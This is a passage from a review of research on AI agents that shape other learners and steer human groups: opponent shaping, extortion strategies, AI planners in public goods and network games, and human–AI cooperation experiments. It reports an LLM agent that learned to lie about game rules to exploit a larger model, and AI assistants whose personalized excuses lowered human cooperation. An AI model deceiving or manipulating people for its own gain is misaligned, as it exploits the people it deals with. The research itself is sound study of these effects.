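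Late in training, the apple picker also began to pay for cleaning attempts that missed the waste. Its partner had stopped missing by then, so the apple picker had probably lost the ability to tell hits from misses. Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from using payments to exploit others, and they note that recipients in their model can't refuse a payment.

### Anticipating the other player's next update

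Even without offering rewards, an agent can similarly calculate how its own moves will affect what the other player learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the agent wants to cooperate with the "opponent". *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with a method called LOLA.

They compare it with a naive learner, which treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' policies and V₁ is the first player's expected payoff, a naive learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent adjusts θ₁ to raise

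V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the update that the other player is about to make if it is a naive learner. That update depends on θ₁, because what the other player learns depends on how the agent plays. The LOLA agent's own update therefore has two parts:

change in θ₁ = direct effect of θ₁ on V₁ + (effect of θ₂ on V₁) × (effect of θ₁ on the other player's update)

with each part multiplied by a step size. A naive learner uses only the first part.

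In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose the other player cooperates with probability θ, regardless of what happened before. Let g be the agent's chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated, minus its chance after the other player defected. Cooperating once costs the other player 1 now and raises the chance of getting 2 in the next round by g. Ignoring the small discount on future rewards, the other player's learning step is

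new θ = θ + step size × (2g − 1)

This is the formula for LIO with 2g in place of C − D, so reciprocity replaces the payment. As in Wolfe and Plotkin's condition, the other player learns to cooperate if g is larger than the cost of cooperating divided by its benefit, which is 0.5 here. A naive agent playing this partner accounts only for its own cost of 1 from cooperating, so it has no incentive to raise g. The second part of LOLA's update adds that incentive. When g is at its maximum of 1, the agent plays tit-for-tat, a strict form of conditional cooperation in which it cooperates after cooperation and defects after defection.

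Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents 50 times, calculating the updates exactly. Pairs of LOLA agents played in a way consistent with tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 20.8% for pairs of naive learners. The table shows the average payoff per round from another comparison.

| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA agent and naive learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
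| Two LOLA agents | −1.04 | −1.04 |

A naive learner did better with a LOLA agent than with another naive learner, although the LOLA agent got the larger share of the gain.

LOLA needs to know the other player's policy, its payoffs and how it learns. When Foerster and colleagues made the agents infer each other's policies from behavior, cooperation weakened. They tested this in a game where two agents pick up red and blue coins, and taking a coin of the other agent's color hurts that agent. About 80% of the coins agents took were their own color when they could read each other's policies, and about 60% were when they had to infer them. Picking up coins indiscriminately would give 50%.

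LOLA also assumes that the other player is naive, which is false when both players use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls this behavior "arrogant," because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return.

Kulkarni and Brunswicker's agent is an opponent shaper too, although they don't use the term. It has no explicit model of how the learners update. But each learner updates 24 times between the first round and the last, and the agent's reward includes what the learners give after those updates, so training favors early moves that teach them to give. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a retrospective on surprising results in AI, describes how M-FOS, a follow-up to LOLA, also shapes opponents without an explicit model.

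Kulkarni and Brunswicker attribute their agent's influence to norms, which would mean the agent changes what the others believe about the group. The method in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) is closer to that description because it targets other agents' beliefs directly. It improved behavior in some simple mixed-motive games, but its results in more complex hidden-role games depended heavily on technical settings.

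### From tit-for-tat to extortion

The size of g also determines how the two players divide the gains from cooperation. Suppose an agent cooperates 60% of the time after the other player cooperates and never after the other player defects, so g is 0.6. If the other player always cooperates, it earns 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−3) = −1.8 per round. This is slightly better than the −2 it would get by always defecting, so it learns to cooperate. The agent earns 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0 = −0.6, which is more than the −1 it would get from mutual cooperation.

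An extortion strategy makes cooperating just worthwhile for its partner and keeps most of the gain. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that the repeated prisoner's dilemma contains a family of such strategies. They use the same mechanism as tit-for-tat but give the partner a smaller reward.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) reports that agents that maximize only their own payoff learn to extort the naive learners they train against. Each training episode covers many games in a row. The naive partner updates its policy between games, and the agent remembers every game, so it can observe how its behavior changes the partner.

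The partner learns from a batch of games played in parallel, so a move in one game affects how it later plays in all of them. Meulemans and colleagues derived a rule that takes this into account:

gradient = sum over all moves of (gradient of the move's log-probability) × (later rewards, averaged over the whole batch)

The gradient is the direction in which training adjusts the policy. A standard method would estimate it by crediting each move only with later rewards in its own game and averaging over games instead of adding them up, which makes a move's effect on the partner's learning hard to detect. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same network with the M-FOS rule, the whole group ended up defecting.

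With the new rule, agents learned to extort naive learners even if they started out always defecting. But when two extorters trained against each other, both became cooperative, because each pushed the other to cooperate more. Learning-aware agents also learned to cooperate with each other when they trained in a group that included naive learners, whom they extorted along the way. In groups without naive learners, every agent ended up defecting, since none could watch a partner learn.

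Meulemans and colleagues use this to explain LOLA's success. A LOLA agent that looks only a few updates ahead predicts a partner that is still much like the real one, which leads to cooperation. When they made it look 20 updates ahead, two LOLA agents tried to extort each other and both earned little.

Extortion can leave the partner better off. In a two-player version of Cleanup, learning-aware agents did some of the cleaning, though less than their naive partners. The learning-aware agents earned about 60% more reward than agents trained with other methods, and their partners earned about 40% more.

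### Inferring who the partner is

These experiments still needed two kinds of players, naive ones that updated often and learning-aware ones that updated rarely. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removed this distinction. Its agents are sequence models, which take in the whole history of a game much as a language model takes in text. They played prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds, half against other learning agents and half against simple fixed strategies chosen at random.

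The agents did not know at first which partner they had, so to do well they had to work it out from the partner's moves and adjust before the game ended. This is in-context learning, where behavior adapts within a game while the network stays the same. The agents ended up cooperating with each other under both a standard learning algorithm and a new one that Weis and colleagues designed.

Cooperation disappeared when the researchers told the agents at the start what kind of partner they had, or when they trained the agents only against each other. In both cases an agent had little reason to learn to adapt during a game, so its partner had no way to influence it.

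Weis and colleagues then tested the explanation one step at a time. They trained an agent against only fixed strategies, froze it, and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first by exploiting how it adapted. When two such extorters trained against each other, they moved toward cooperation, as in the earlier work. Adaptability therefore made agents open to both cooperation and extortion.

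### Language models that shape each other

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested shaping with copies of Gemma 2, a small Google language model with about 2 billion parameters. One copy, the shaper, updated after every five episodes of 20 rounds. Its opponent updated after each episode, so the shaper could learn from how the opponent changed. Each model chose its move by producing a single word or letter.

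The experiments used several games besides the prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, each player wants the other to swerve, and both do badly if neither does. In the stag hunt, both do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare alone is safer. The table shows average payoffs per round after training.

| Game | Each of two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
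| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The shaper slightly more than tripled both players' payoffs in the stag hunt, where their interests mostly agree, but took almost all of the payoff for itself in the prisoner's dilemma.

The opponent's payoff of 0.10 is lower than ordinary extortion can explain. An extorter has to leave its partner at least slightly better off than mutual defection, which gives each player 1 here. This opponent kept cooperating even though it could have scored higher by defecting. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the opponent continued to cooperate, and then slowly reduced it to almost nothing. By that time the opponent may have been trying defection too rarely to learn that it gave a higher payoff.

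In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to train language models that cooperate without being easy to exploit. They first showed that ordinary reinforcement learning made models from several families greedy, even those that started out fairly cooperative.

The main test was a game in which two players divide coins over several rounds. Each player gets a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and the coins are worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages and then propose how many coins to take. Together they earn the most if they are honest about their hands and give the coins to whoever values them more.

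To train agents for this, Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. A move's advantage is how much better it turned out than expected. Leaving out some discounting, the method weights each move by

own advantage + β × partner's advantage × sum of own earlier advantages

where β sets the strength of the second part. If things have gone well for the agent so far, training favors moves that help its partner. If they have gone badly, it favors moves that hurt its partner. This builds reciprocity into the training, without the expensive calculations that make LOLA impractical for language models. The table compares it with training on an agent's own reward and with training on the sum of both players' rewards.

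| First player trained with | Second player trained with | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | Summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

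Agents trained on the summed rewards did best with each other and worst with a greedy partner. Kulkarni and Brunswicker's agent could have the same weakness, because its reward also gives it no reason to protect its own payoff. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment lost some of the gains from cooperation but protected their own payoffs much better.

Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to exploit a fixed partner. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI running with low reasoning effort, the new agent learned to lie about the rules. For instance, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model went along with this. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agents couldn't exploit their partner and learned to cooperate.

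The method isn't reliable yet. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. With the same settings, all three runs on a different model, Olmo 3, broke down and produced garbled text. Training also requires access to the other player's rewards, though the finished agent doesn't need it. The main models trained in this work are small, with about 2 billion parameters for Garcia Segura and colleagues and 7 billion for Piche and colleagues. Far more capable models might be better at shaping, resisting it, or both.

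### Protecting the player being shaped

Most attempts to limit exploitation protect the trained agent, and its partner benefits only if it can reciprocate. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, for example, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to produce a learning rule, which they call DUOS, instead of designing one by hand. They repeatedly created opponents that specialized in exploiting the current rule, then trained the rule against them. In matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, this reduced what a specialized opponent could win per round from 0.376 to 0.144.

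The same method produced an agent that exploits others. In the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner playing against DUOS ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the games with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match onward, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its cooperation came from the way DUOS kept changing its behavior. Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 93.4% of rounds. DUOS influences other learners without access to their policies or payoffs, which removes a practical obstacle to using such methods on strangers.

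DUOS also came first in a prisoner's dilemma tournament of nine methods, although it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. The tournament counted total reward, so mutual cooperation was worth more than narrowly beating an opponent at a low score. Lee and colleagues' reconstruction of the method from Meulemans and colleagues came last. The reconstruction was built purely for shaping, while the original relied on mixed groups to produce cooperation, so the result is weak evidence against the original.

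Changing the shaper's reward protects the other player more directly. Garcia Segura and colleagues made mutual cooperation the shaper's best outcome in the prisoner's dilemma. All the pairs then cooperated, and the opponent earned 2.86 per round instead of 0.10. Rewarding the shaper for the sum of both payoffs didn't work, because the shaper's best move was then to cooperate even against a defector, so the opponent was free to defect.

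The reward for Kulkarni and Brunswicker's agent depends on how much the learners give, not on what the agent or the learners earn. In their simulations, an aspiration level of 1 protects the learners. A contributor gives less whenever it earns less than 1, the amount it would earn if nobody gave, so the agent can't keep it giving at a loss for long. But a level below 0.4 best described the students in Horita and colleagues' experiment. A learner with that level stays satisfied even if it gives its whole token every round while everyone else gives nothing. Its giving raises the agent's reward, although the learner earns 0.4 instead of 1.

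## Planners that change a group's links or share out its resources

An agent that can only contribute treats everyone in its group alike, so a free rider gains as much from its token as a contributor does. A social planner, which sets or recommends the conditions under which others play, can treat them differently. It might suggest that a contributor stop dealing with a free rider, or give a larger share of a common pool to people who put more back. Unlike Kulkarni and Brunswicker's agent, planners of both kinds have steered groups of real people playing for money.

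### Bots that suggest new partners

Useful planners can be very simple. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, used bots that followed fixed rules and did not learn. They recruited 1,024 people online and arranged them in 64 networks of 16, with each person initially linked to about four others. In each round, a person either cooperated with all their neighbors, paying 5 cents per neighbor to give each one 10 cents, or defected against all of them, which cost and gave nothing. The players didn't know that the game would last 30 rounds.

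Suppose a cooperator has six neighbors, four of whom also cooperate. The cooperator receives 40 cents and pays 30, gaining 10. Cutting the links to the two defectors would raise the gain to 20 cents. This would make cooperating less costly, but the temptation to defect would remain, because a defector with the same six neighbors earns 40 cents.

After each round, 5% of all pairs got a chance to change their link. One person in the pair could cut the link or form a new one, knowing what the other had just done. In most groups the researchers also added 16 bots, each linked to one person. Some bots gave their person an extra chance each round to change a link with somebody else. The table shows how cooperation changed in four conditions, with eight groups in each.

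| What the bots offered | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Random changes | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| New links to cooperators | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Cutting links to defectors | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots that always cooperated but offered no changes didn't noticeably slow the decline, and neither did bots that played tit-for-tat. They had little to offer, since someone with five or six neighbors paid about 27 cents to cooperate and a tit-for-tat bot returned only 10 cents of that in the next round.

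The impressive rise to 79.4% comes from only eight groups, which happened to start low. First-round cooperation, which the bots couldn't have affected, averaged 68.2% across the six main conditions. Measured from that average, the gain is about 11 percentage points instead of 19. Random offers were also enough to stop the decline, and they account for about three-quarters of the final gap between the best bots and no bots. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving people more chances to change partners.

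Offering new links to cooperators backfired. People cooperated less when they had more neighbors, and more when more of those neighbors cooperated. The new links let defectors connect to cooperators, who then had to pay for neighbors who gave nothing back.

Offers of new links worked better later in the game. In a second experiment, Shirado and Christakis put a single bot with five links into each of eight groups. The bot dropped its own links to defectors and sought out cooperators. If a cooperator linked to the bot had a defecting neighbor, the bot suggested that the cooperator cut that link. Otherwise, it suggested linking to another cooperator. Cooperation was significantly higher than in groups without a bot. By the later rounds, more than half of the bot's interventions were offers of new links, which had failed when bots made them from the start.

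The researchers also tried telling people which neighbors were bots and which suggestions came from them. The link-cutting bots still raised cooperation.

### A trained planner that keeps defectors connected

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues trained a planner to find its own strategy in nearly the same game. The costs and benefits were the same and groups again had 16 people, but the game lasted 15 rounds. The planner stayed outside the network, saw all the links and everyone's latest choice, and recommended which links to make or cut. People could reject its recommendations.

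The planner was a graph neural network, which takes in the connections between people as well as facts about each person. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning over up to 50 million simulated rounds. Its reward combined the players' accumulated money with a measure of how good its recommendations were. They repeated the training 30 times from different random starts and got similar policies, so the strategy probably wasn't an accident of one run.

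They then tested one of these planners with 208 people in 13 groups and compared it with three alternatives. Cooperation began at an average of 69.5% across all four conditions. It ended at 77.7% with the trained planner, 61.2% with a fixed rule that clustered cooperators together, 57.0% with random recommendations and 42.8% in networks that never changed.

The clustering rule uses the same idea as the link-cutting bots, but cooperation fell under it instead of rising. The experiments differ in several ways, including the number of rounds and how the suggestions reached people, so this isn't a failed replication. Still, separating defectors from cooperators doesn't reliably raise cooperation.

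The trained planner took a gentler approach. The table shows how often it recommended a change when it had the chance.

| Latest choices of the pair | Recommended a missing link | Recommended cutting an existing link |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 99% | 3% |
| One cooperated, one defected | 58% | 50% |
| Both defected | 0% | 100% |

Early in the game, the planner often connected defectors to cooperators, but later it increasingly cut such links. Defectors received an average of 1.4 recommendations per round to connect with a cooperator in the first four rounds, and 0.9 in the last four. Because the planner also broke up pairs of defectors, a typical defector had only a few neighbors, nearly all of them cooperators. Cooperators had many neighbors and made up about 97% of the network's well-connected core.

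### Why the gentle approach worked

Earlier researchers expected defectors to change once defecting earned them less than cooperating. But under the trained planner, defectors earned on average at least as much as cooperators throughout the game.

For example, a defector with four cooperating neighbors earns 40 cents. A cooperator with ten cooperating neighbors and two defecting ones also earns 40 cents, because it receives a dollar and pays 60 cents. If the defector starts cooperating, it earns only 20 cents that round. Yet overall cooperation rose, so more people must have switched to cooperating than to defecting.

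Kulkarni and Brunswicker's simulated low givers would probably react differently, since a partner's generosity makes them give even less. The people in these groups behaved more like the low givers in Horita and colleagues' experiment, who tended to respond to generosity by giving more. McKee and colleagues think preferences for fairness and conformity probably contributed to this behavior.

To check that they had understood the planner, McKee and colleagues wrote a simple version of its strategy. This "encouragement" planner used only the two players' latest choices and the round number. For a linked cooperator and defector, it recommended cutting the link 4.8% of the time in round 1 and 72.2% of the time in the last round. With 224 new participants, it raised cooperation about as much as the neural network had. A short table of probabilities was therefore enough to carry out the strategy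 the network had found.

The trained planner also created more links than the alternatives, but the number of links alone does not explain its success. Cooperation declined under another planner that created a similar number of links without considering who had cooperated. A planner that connected people as much as possible did even worse. In a fully connected group of 16, cooperating costs 75 cents per round, and a defector can collect from every cooperator.

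The bots that offered links to cooperators were also conciliatory, but they failed badly. The main difference is that the bots only added links, so neighborhoods grew and defectors could link to many cooperators. The trained planner kept defectors' neighborhoods small and protected cooperators more over time.

### Dividing what the group produces

A planner that controls the common pool can remove the dilemma. If it divided the four-player game's pool in proportion to contributions, players would get back 1.6 tokens for every token they put in, instead of 0.4, and even a selfish player would give everything.

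This becomes less fair when some players have more to give. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier planner for a public goods game in which one player received 10 coins per round and the other three received between 2 and 10. Its designers trained it to win players' votes. It learned to reward people for the fraction of their coins they gave, so giving 1 coin out of 2 counted as much as giving 5 out of 10. It also withheld money from people who gave a small fraction, which encouraged everyone to give at least half. People preferred it to several rules the researchers had designed and to human planners.

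The problem is harder when the amount people return determines how much there is to share later. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which four players depend on a pool that starts with 200 units. In each round, a planner divides some or all of the pool among them. Each player decides how much to return and keeps the rest as earnings. Whatever they return grows by 40%, but the pool can't exceed 200 units.

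If the planner hands out everything, the players must return about 71% of it to keep the pool the same size, because 0.71 × 1.4 is roughly 1. With a full pool, the group can keep about 57 units per round indefinitely. If they return only half, the pool shrinks by 30% each round and falls below 6 units after ten rounds.

The researchers began with a family of simple rules:

allocation = w × equal share of the pool + (1 − w) × share in proportion to what the player last returned

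At w = 1 everyone gets the same amount, and at w = 0 players get shares in proportion to what they returned. Koster and colleagues describe the proportional rule as strictly conditional cooperation. Suppose four players return 30, 20, 10 and 0 units, which grow to a total of 84. The equal rule gives each player 21 units, and the proportional rule gives them 42, 28, 14 and 0.

In this example the proportional rule gives each player exactly 1.4 times what they returned, so the common pool works like four private accounts. Anyone who keeps too much receives less each time, and anyone who returns nothing is permanently excluded, so the rule punishes defection as permanently as GRIM does.

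Neither the equal rule nor the proportional rule worked well with people. Under the equal rule, only 5% of games reached round 40 with all four players still receiving something. Under an even mixture of the two rules, 30% did. The proportional rule kept at least one player going in 60% of games, but never all four.

Koster and colleagues then trained a planner to maximize the players' total earnings. In 40 new groups, players under this planner earned about 150% more than those under the proportional rule. Earnings were also more equal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and near 1 when one person earns everything, fell from just under 0.4 to just over 0.2. The planner kept at least one player active to the end in 65% of games, and all four players were still active in slightly more than half of those games.

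When the pool was low, the planner favored people who returned a lot. It usually excluded defectors for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. As the pool filled, it shared more equally.

The limit on the pool helps explain why this was efficient. The pool is full once the players have returned 143 units, and anything more they return is wasted. Including people who keep more than their share therefore does little harm when the pool is full. Koster and colleagues found that bringing excluded players back at this stage moved average returns close to the ideal level.

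They also found that larger offers correlated with larger returns in the same round, and they suggest that the planner was coaxing people into giving back. Some of this correlation is automatic, because nobody can return more than they receive.

### A simpler rule that players preferred

The researchers turned these observations into a rule they could explain. They kept the original formula but let w depend on the pool size R:

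w = (R / 200)²²

They chose the exponent, 22, by trying many values on simulated players. This value makes the rule almost entirely proportional until the pool is nearly full. The table shows what happens to someone who returned nothing in the previous round.

| Pool size | Weight on equal sharing | Units for a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 50 |
| 190 | 32% | 15.4 |
| 180 | 10% | 4.4 |
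| 150 | 0.2% | 0.07 |

Players could return only whole units, so anyone who received less than 1 could not contribute. Under the formula, this happens to a defector whenever the pool is below about 169. The others then have to rebuild the pool before the defector can contribute again.

In new groups, total earnings under this rule did not differ significantly from those under the trained planner, and earnings were distributed more equally. Koster and colleagues then trained a second planner on a larger set of human games. In a comparison with 80 groups each, the second planner produced somewhat higher earnings than the simple rule, but again more inequality.

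Players clearly preferred the simple rule to the trained planner. They rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again. But players under the simple rule had read how it would treat them, while those under the trained planner had read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. It is therefore unclear whether players preferred the rule itself or rated it higher because it was explained better, although being easy to explain is an advantage of the rule.

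In a final experiment, the same groups played three games in a row. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the second trained planner but fell under the proportional rule, even though the researchers had told players under that rule exactly how much they could keep without shrinking the pool. People evidently didn't learn to exploit the planner over three games.

### What each planner can see and control

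The planners had quite different powers, which makes their success rates hard to compare.

| | What it observes | What it controls | Can players refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link-suggesting bot | Recent choices nearby | A few chances to change links | Yes |
| Trained link planner | All links and latest choices | Recommendations across the network | Yes |
| Trained pool planner | Pool size, allocations and returns | What every player receives | No |
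| Nudging agent | Players' contributions | Its own contribution | No |

The link planner had no memory of earlier rounds, while the pool planner did. The designers rewarded both at least partly for what the players earned. Such a reward discourages a planner from keeping people in an arrangement that makes them poorer, though a reward for total earnings doesn't protect any one person.

Fu and colleagues use "immersive control" for agents inside a network, like the link-suggesting bots, and contrast it with control from a central position. Embedded agents need less information and authority than a central controller. Shirado and Christakis point out that their bots did not gather information centrally or enforce rules, so an ordinary group member could in principle do what the bots did.

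A central planner needs a platform that lets it see everything, and someone usually has to decide to put it in charge. McKee and colleagues suggest that people might also need a way to opt out of dealing with it.

### Training on simulated people

Both trained planners practiced on simulated people before meeting real ones, but the researchers built those people from data on how humans had played the game. McKee and colleagues used a short formula. After the first round, a simulated person's chance of cooperating was

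1 / (1 + e^−z)

where z is a weighted sum of the number of neighbors, the number who cooperated and the share who cooperated, plus a random number for the person's general willingness to cooperate. Another part of the model set the chance of accepting a recommendation. The researchers chose the weights to fit people's behavior in the comparison groups.

This formula doesn't include earnings, so making defection unprofitable could not, by itself, have changed a simulated defector's behavior. The planner could influence simulated people only through the size and makeup of their neighborhoods, and it learned to give defectors small, cooperative ones. Because this strategy was partly built into the model, the experiment with real people was essential. It showed that the model reflected some of how people actually behave.

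Koster and colleagues assumed less about what drives people. They used behavioral cloning, training neural networks with memory to predict how much a person would return, given the latest allocations, earlier returns and the size of the pool. The first clones, trained on 537 games, closely predicted the results of the human experiments. They also correctly predicted how well the simple rule would do, although none of their training games had used it.

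Planners trained on less realistic simulated people can learn very bad policies. Tacchetti and colleagues discuss the AI Economist, which learned to set taxes for simulated workers who maximized their own well-being. It chose rates that few governments would consider, above 50% at every income level and up to 80% for people on lower incomes. An early test with human volunteers had unclear results.

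Human data alone isn't enough to train a planner. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that designers need a good model of people to train the planner, but can't see how people respond to it until it is finished. One solution is to alternate between collecting data and training. In one project, researchers started with a random way of redistributing money, recorded how people played and voted, trained a better planner on models that imitated those people, and repeated the process. After about seven rounds, the planner was more popular than strong rules designed by humans. Koster and colleagues similarly included games with a prototype planner in their first set of training data.

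Clones are also unreliable far outside the situations they learned from. They may miss a sudden shift in a whole group's behavior, and they won't produce new ways to exploit the planner. People who know that their choices will train a future planner might also act differently to influence it. Koster and colleagues' clones predicted that games under the trained planner would last an average of 271 rounds, but the human games stopped at 40, so that forecast is untested.

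Some researchers now use language models as simulated people because this requires little or no new human data. In *LLM Economist* (2025), one language model set taxes for a population of other language models, which simulated people with different occupations and attitudes. Its taxes produced social welfare similar to that under a standard formula for optimal taxes. This is a useful check on the planner, but it doesn't show whether real people would respond as the simulated taxpayers did.

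A close match to past behavior may not be enough either. *General Social Agents* (2025) gives the example of people who offer between 6 and 9 units in a money-sharing game. A language model told to pick random numbers between 6 and 9 would fit these offers well, but would probably be useless for predicting what the same people would do in a new public goods game. The model's instructions have to capture the reasons for people's choices.

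*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that language models can reliably stand in for people only where people choose roughly as a rational agent would. If so, public goods games are among the worst places to use them, because conditional cooperation departs from what a selfish, rational player would do.

Kulkarni and Brunswicker could test their agent more convincingly by training it against models that imitate people playing the same public goods game, then putting it into human groups.

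### Larger networks and lighter touches

Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, tested whether allocation planners can work when people belong to several overlapping groups. They simulated 50 players, each at the center of a small pool shared with their neighbors. Players copied neighbors who earned more, and those who became too poor could no longer cooperate. Equal sharing led to almost no cooperation, and proportional sharing led to about 50% cooperation but severe inequality.

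The planner failed in all eight training runs when it started from scratch, but succeeded in seven of eight when it first imitated a set of simpler rules that included Koster and colleagues' pool-dependent one. Cooperation reached nearly 100% on the scale-free networks used in training, where a few people have many links. But on new networks and over much longer games, the planner's performance eventually declined on two of the four network types.

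Oin and colleagues then extracted a simpler rule from its behavior. The rule depends on how much money the people around a pool have and how many links the person at its center has. It maintained high cooperation on all four types of network. As with the two earlier planners, a simple copy preserved most of what the neural network had learned, and this copy was also more robust than the network. However, the study had no human players, and people may not copy successful neighbors the way the model assumes.

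Changing people's options or payoffs may have more lasting effects than lighter forms of influence. Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025), in *From self-interest to collective action*, changed only the default amount that people would take from a common resource. A low default reduced how much people took and a high one increased it, but both effects were temporary, and the reduction faded faster. The planners that changed links kept intervening throughout the game, so those experiments don't show whether cooperation would have lasted if the planners had stopped.

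Persuasion produced a similar imbalance. Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, gave 1,283 people AI assistants in a game where small groups face a shared risk unless their members contribute enough. Assistants that tailored their arguments to how much each person cared about others' earnings raised contributions and helped more groups succeed, but the effect faded after the first few rounds. Assistants that instead offered excuses for selfish choices lowered contributions by more than the cooperative assistants had raised them, and this effect lasted much longer, especially when the excuses were personalized.

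## Whether people contribute more when a machine does

Unlike a planner, an agent that can only contribute depends on people giving more because it gave. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (2026), Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut came closest to testing this with people, and they found little sign of it.

### One machine among three people

The experiment put three people and one programmed player in each group, and the final results include 236 people. Each group played ten rounds, with 100 tokens per player per round. The pool grew by a factor of 1.5, so each contributed token returned 0.375 tokens to every player, slightly less than in Kulkarni and Brunswicker's model.

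The programmed player always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. Participants didn't know which rule it followed. Some groups believed it was a human, and others believed it was an AI. After each round, participants saw the group's total and their own earnings, but not what any other member had given.

Mutzner and colleagues expected people to give less with an AI, more with a generous player and less with a free rider, but found no clear sign of any of these effects. In all six versions, people gave roughly 40 to 50 tokens at first and roughly 30 to 40 by the end, and the averages under the three rules largely overlapped.

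The researchers then used a regression to predict what a person would give in each round.

| Predictor | Change in tokens given | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each token the others gave last round | +0.14 | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| Each token the person gave last round | +0.28 | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Each further round | −0.59 | −0.92 to −0.26 |
| Matching player instead of always-giving player | −2.82 | −8.24 to 2.59 |
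| Free-riding player instead of always-giving player | +1.10 | −4.54 to 6.73 |
| Label "human" instead of "AI" | +1.09 | −5.31 to 7.49 |

People also responded to the others' contributions about equally strongly under both labels.

A difference that isn't statistically significant could still be large if the study is small. The researchers therefore added an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen limit of 5 tokens. They estimated that people gave 0.4 fewer tokens with an AI, with a 90% interval from 3.75 fewer to 2.95 more. The whole interval is within the limit, though the researchers hadn't preregistered this test.

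When asked about norms, the typical participant thought that the others had given 40.8 tokens, almost exactly the real figure of 41, and that the group expected about 46. Participants rated giving 100 tokens as no more socially acceptable than giving 75. A machine that gives everything therefore goes well beyond what people think the norm requires.

### What the regression leaves out

The coefficients for the three rules are a poor measure of the machine's influence, because a generous player influences people by adding to the pool, and the regression already includes that contribution in its term for what the others gave last round.

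Suppose one person's partners gave 150 tokens, including 100 from the machine, and another person's partners also gave 150, but the machine gave none of it. Both people see the same total, so they have little reason to act differently. The regression coefficients for the rules compare people who see the same total, so they would be close to zero even if the machine strongly influenced people by changing that total.

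The first row of the table is a better guide, but it depends on whether "the others" means their total or their average, which Mutzner and colleagues don't specify. The average fits much better. For someone in a group where everybody gives 41 tokens, the equation predicts

25.07 + 0.14 × 41 + 0.28 × 41 ≈ 42

where 25.07 is the regression's starting value. Using the total of 123 instead would give a prediction of 54, far above what people actually gave.

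A machine that switches from giving nothing to giving everything raises the average contribution of a person's three partners by 33 tokens. This should raise the person's next contribution by about 33 × 0.14, or 4.7 tokens. The effect then grows a little as people respond to each other and to their own earlier giving. It would level off at about 7 tokens per person, or 22 for the three of them, compared with the 100 the machine adds. Fischbacher and Gächter's average schedule implies a total response of nearly 60 tokens from the three.

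The experiment could easily have missed an effect of this size. Individual averages had a standard deviation of about 21 tokens, so a comparison between two rules has a margin of error of at least 6 or 7 tokens. The true margin is probably larger, because people in the same group influence each other and there were only about 26 groups per rule. The raw averages rule out a dramatic effect, but the order of the rules is unclear, since the paper describes free-riding groups as in the middle in one place and slightly lower in another.

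The equivalence test has a similar problem. It adjusts for what everyone gave in the previous round, so it measures how much the label changes giving from one round to the next, and small differences can build up over the game. By the same arithmetic as before, the interval for the eventual gap would run from about 6 tokens less with an AI to about 5 more. The label probably matters little in this setting, but the 5-token limit is slightly too tight.

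### People who always give

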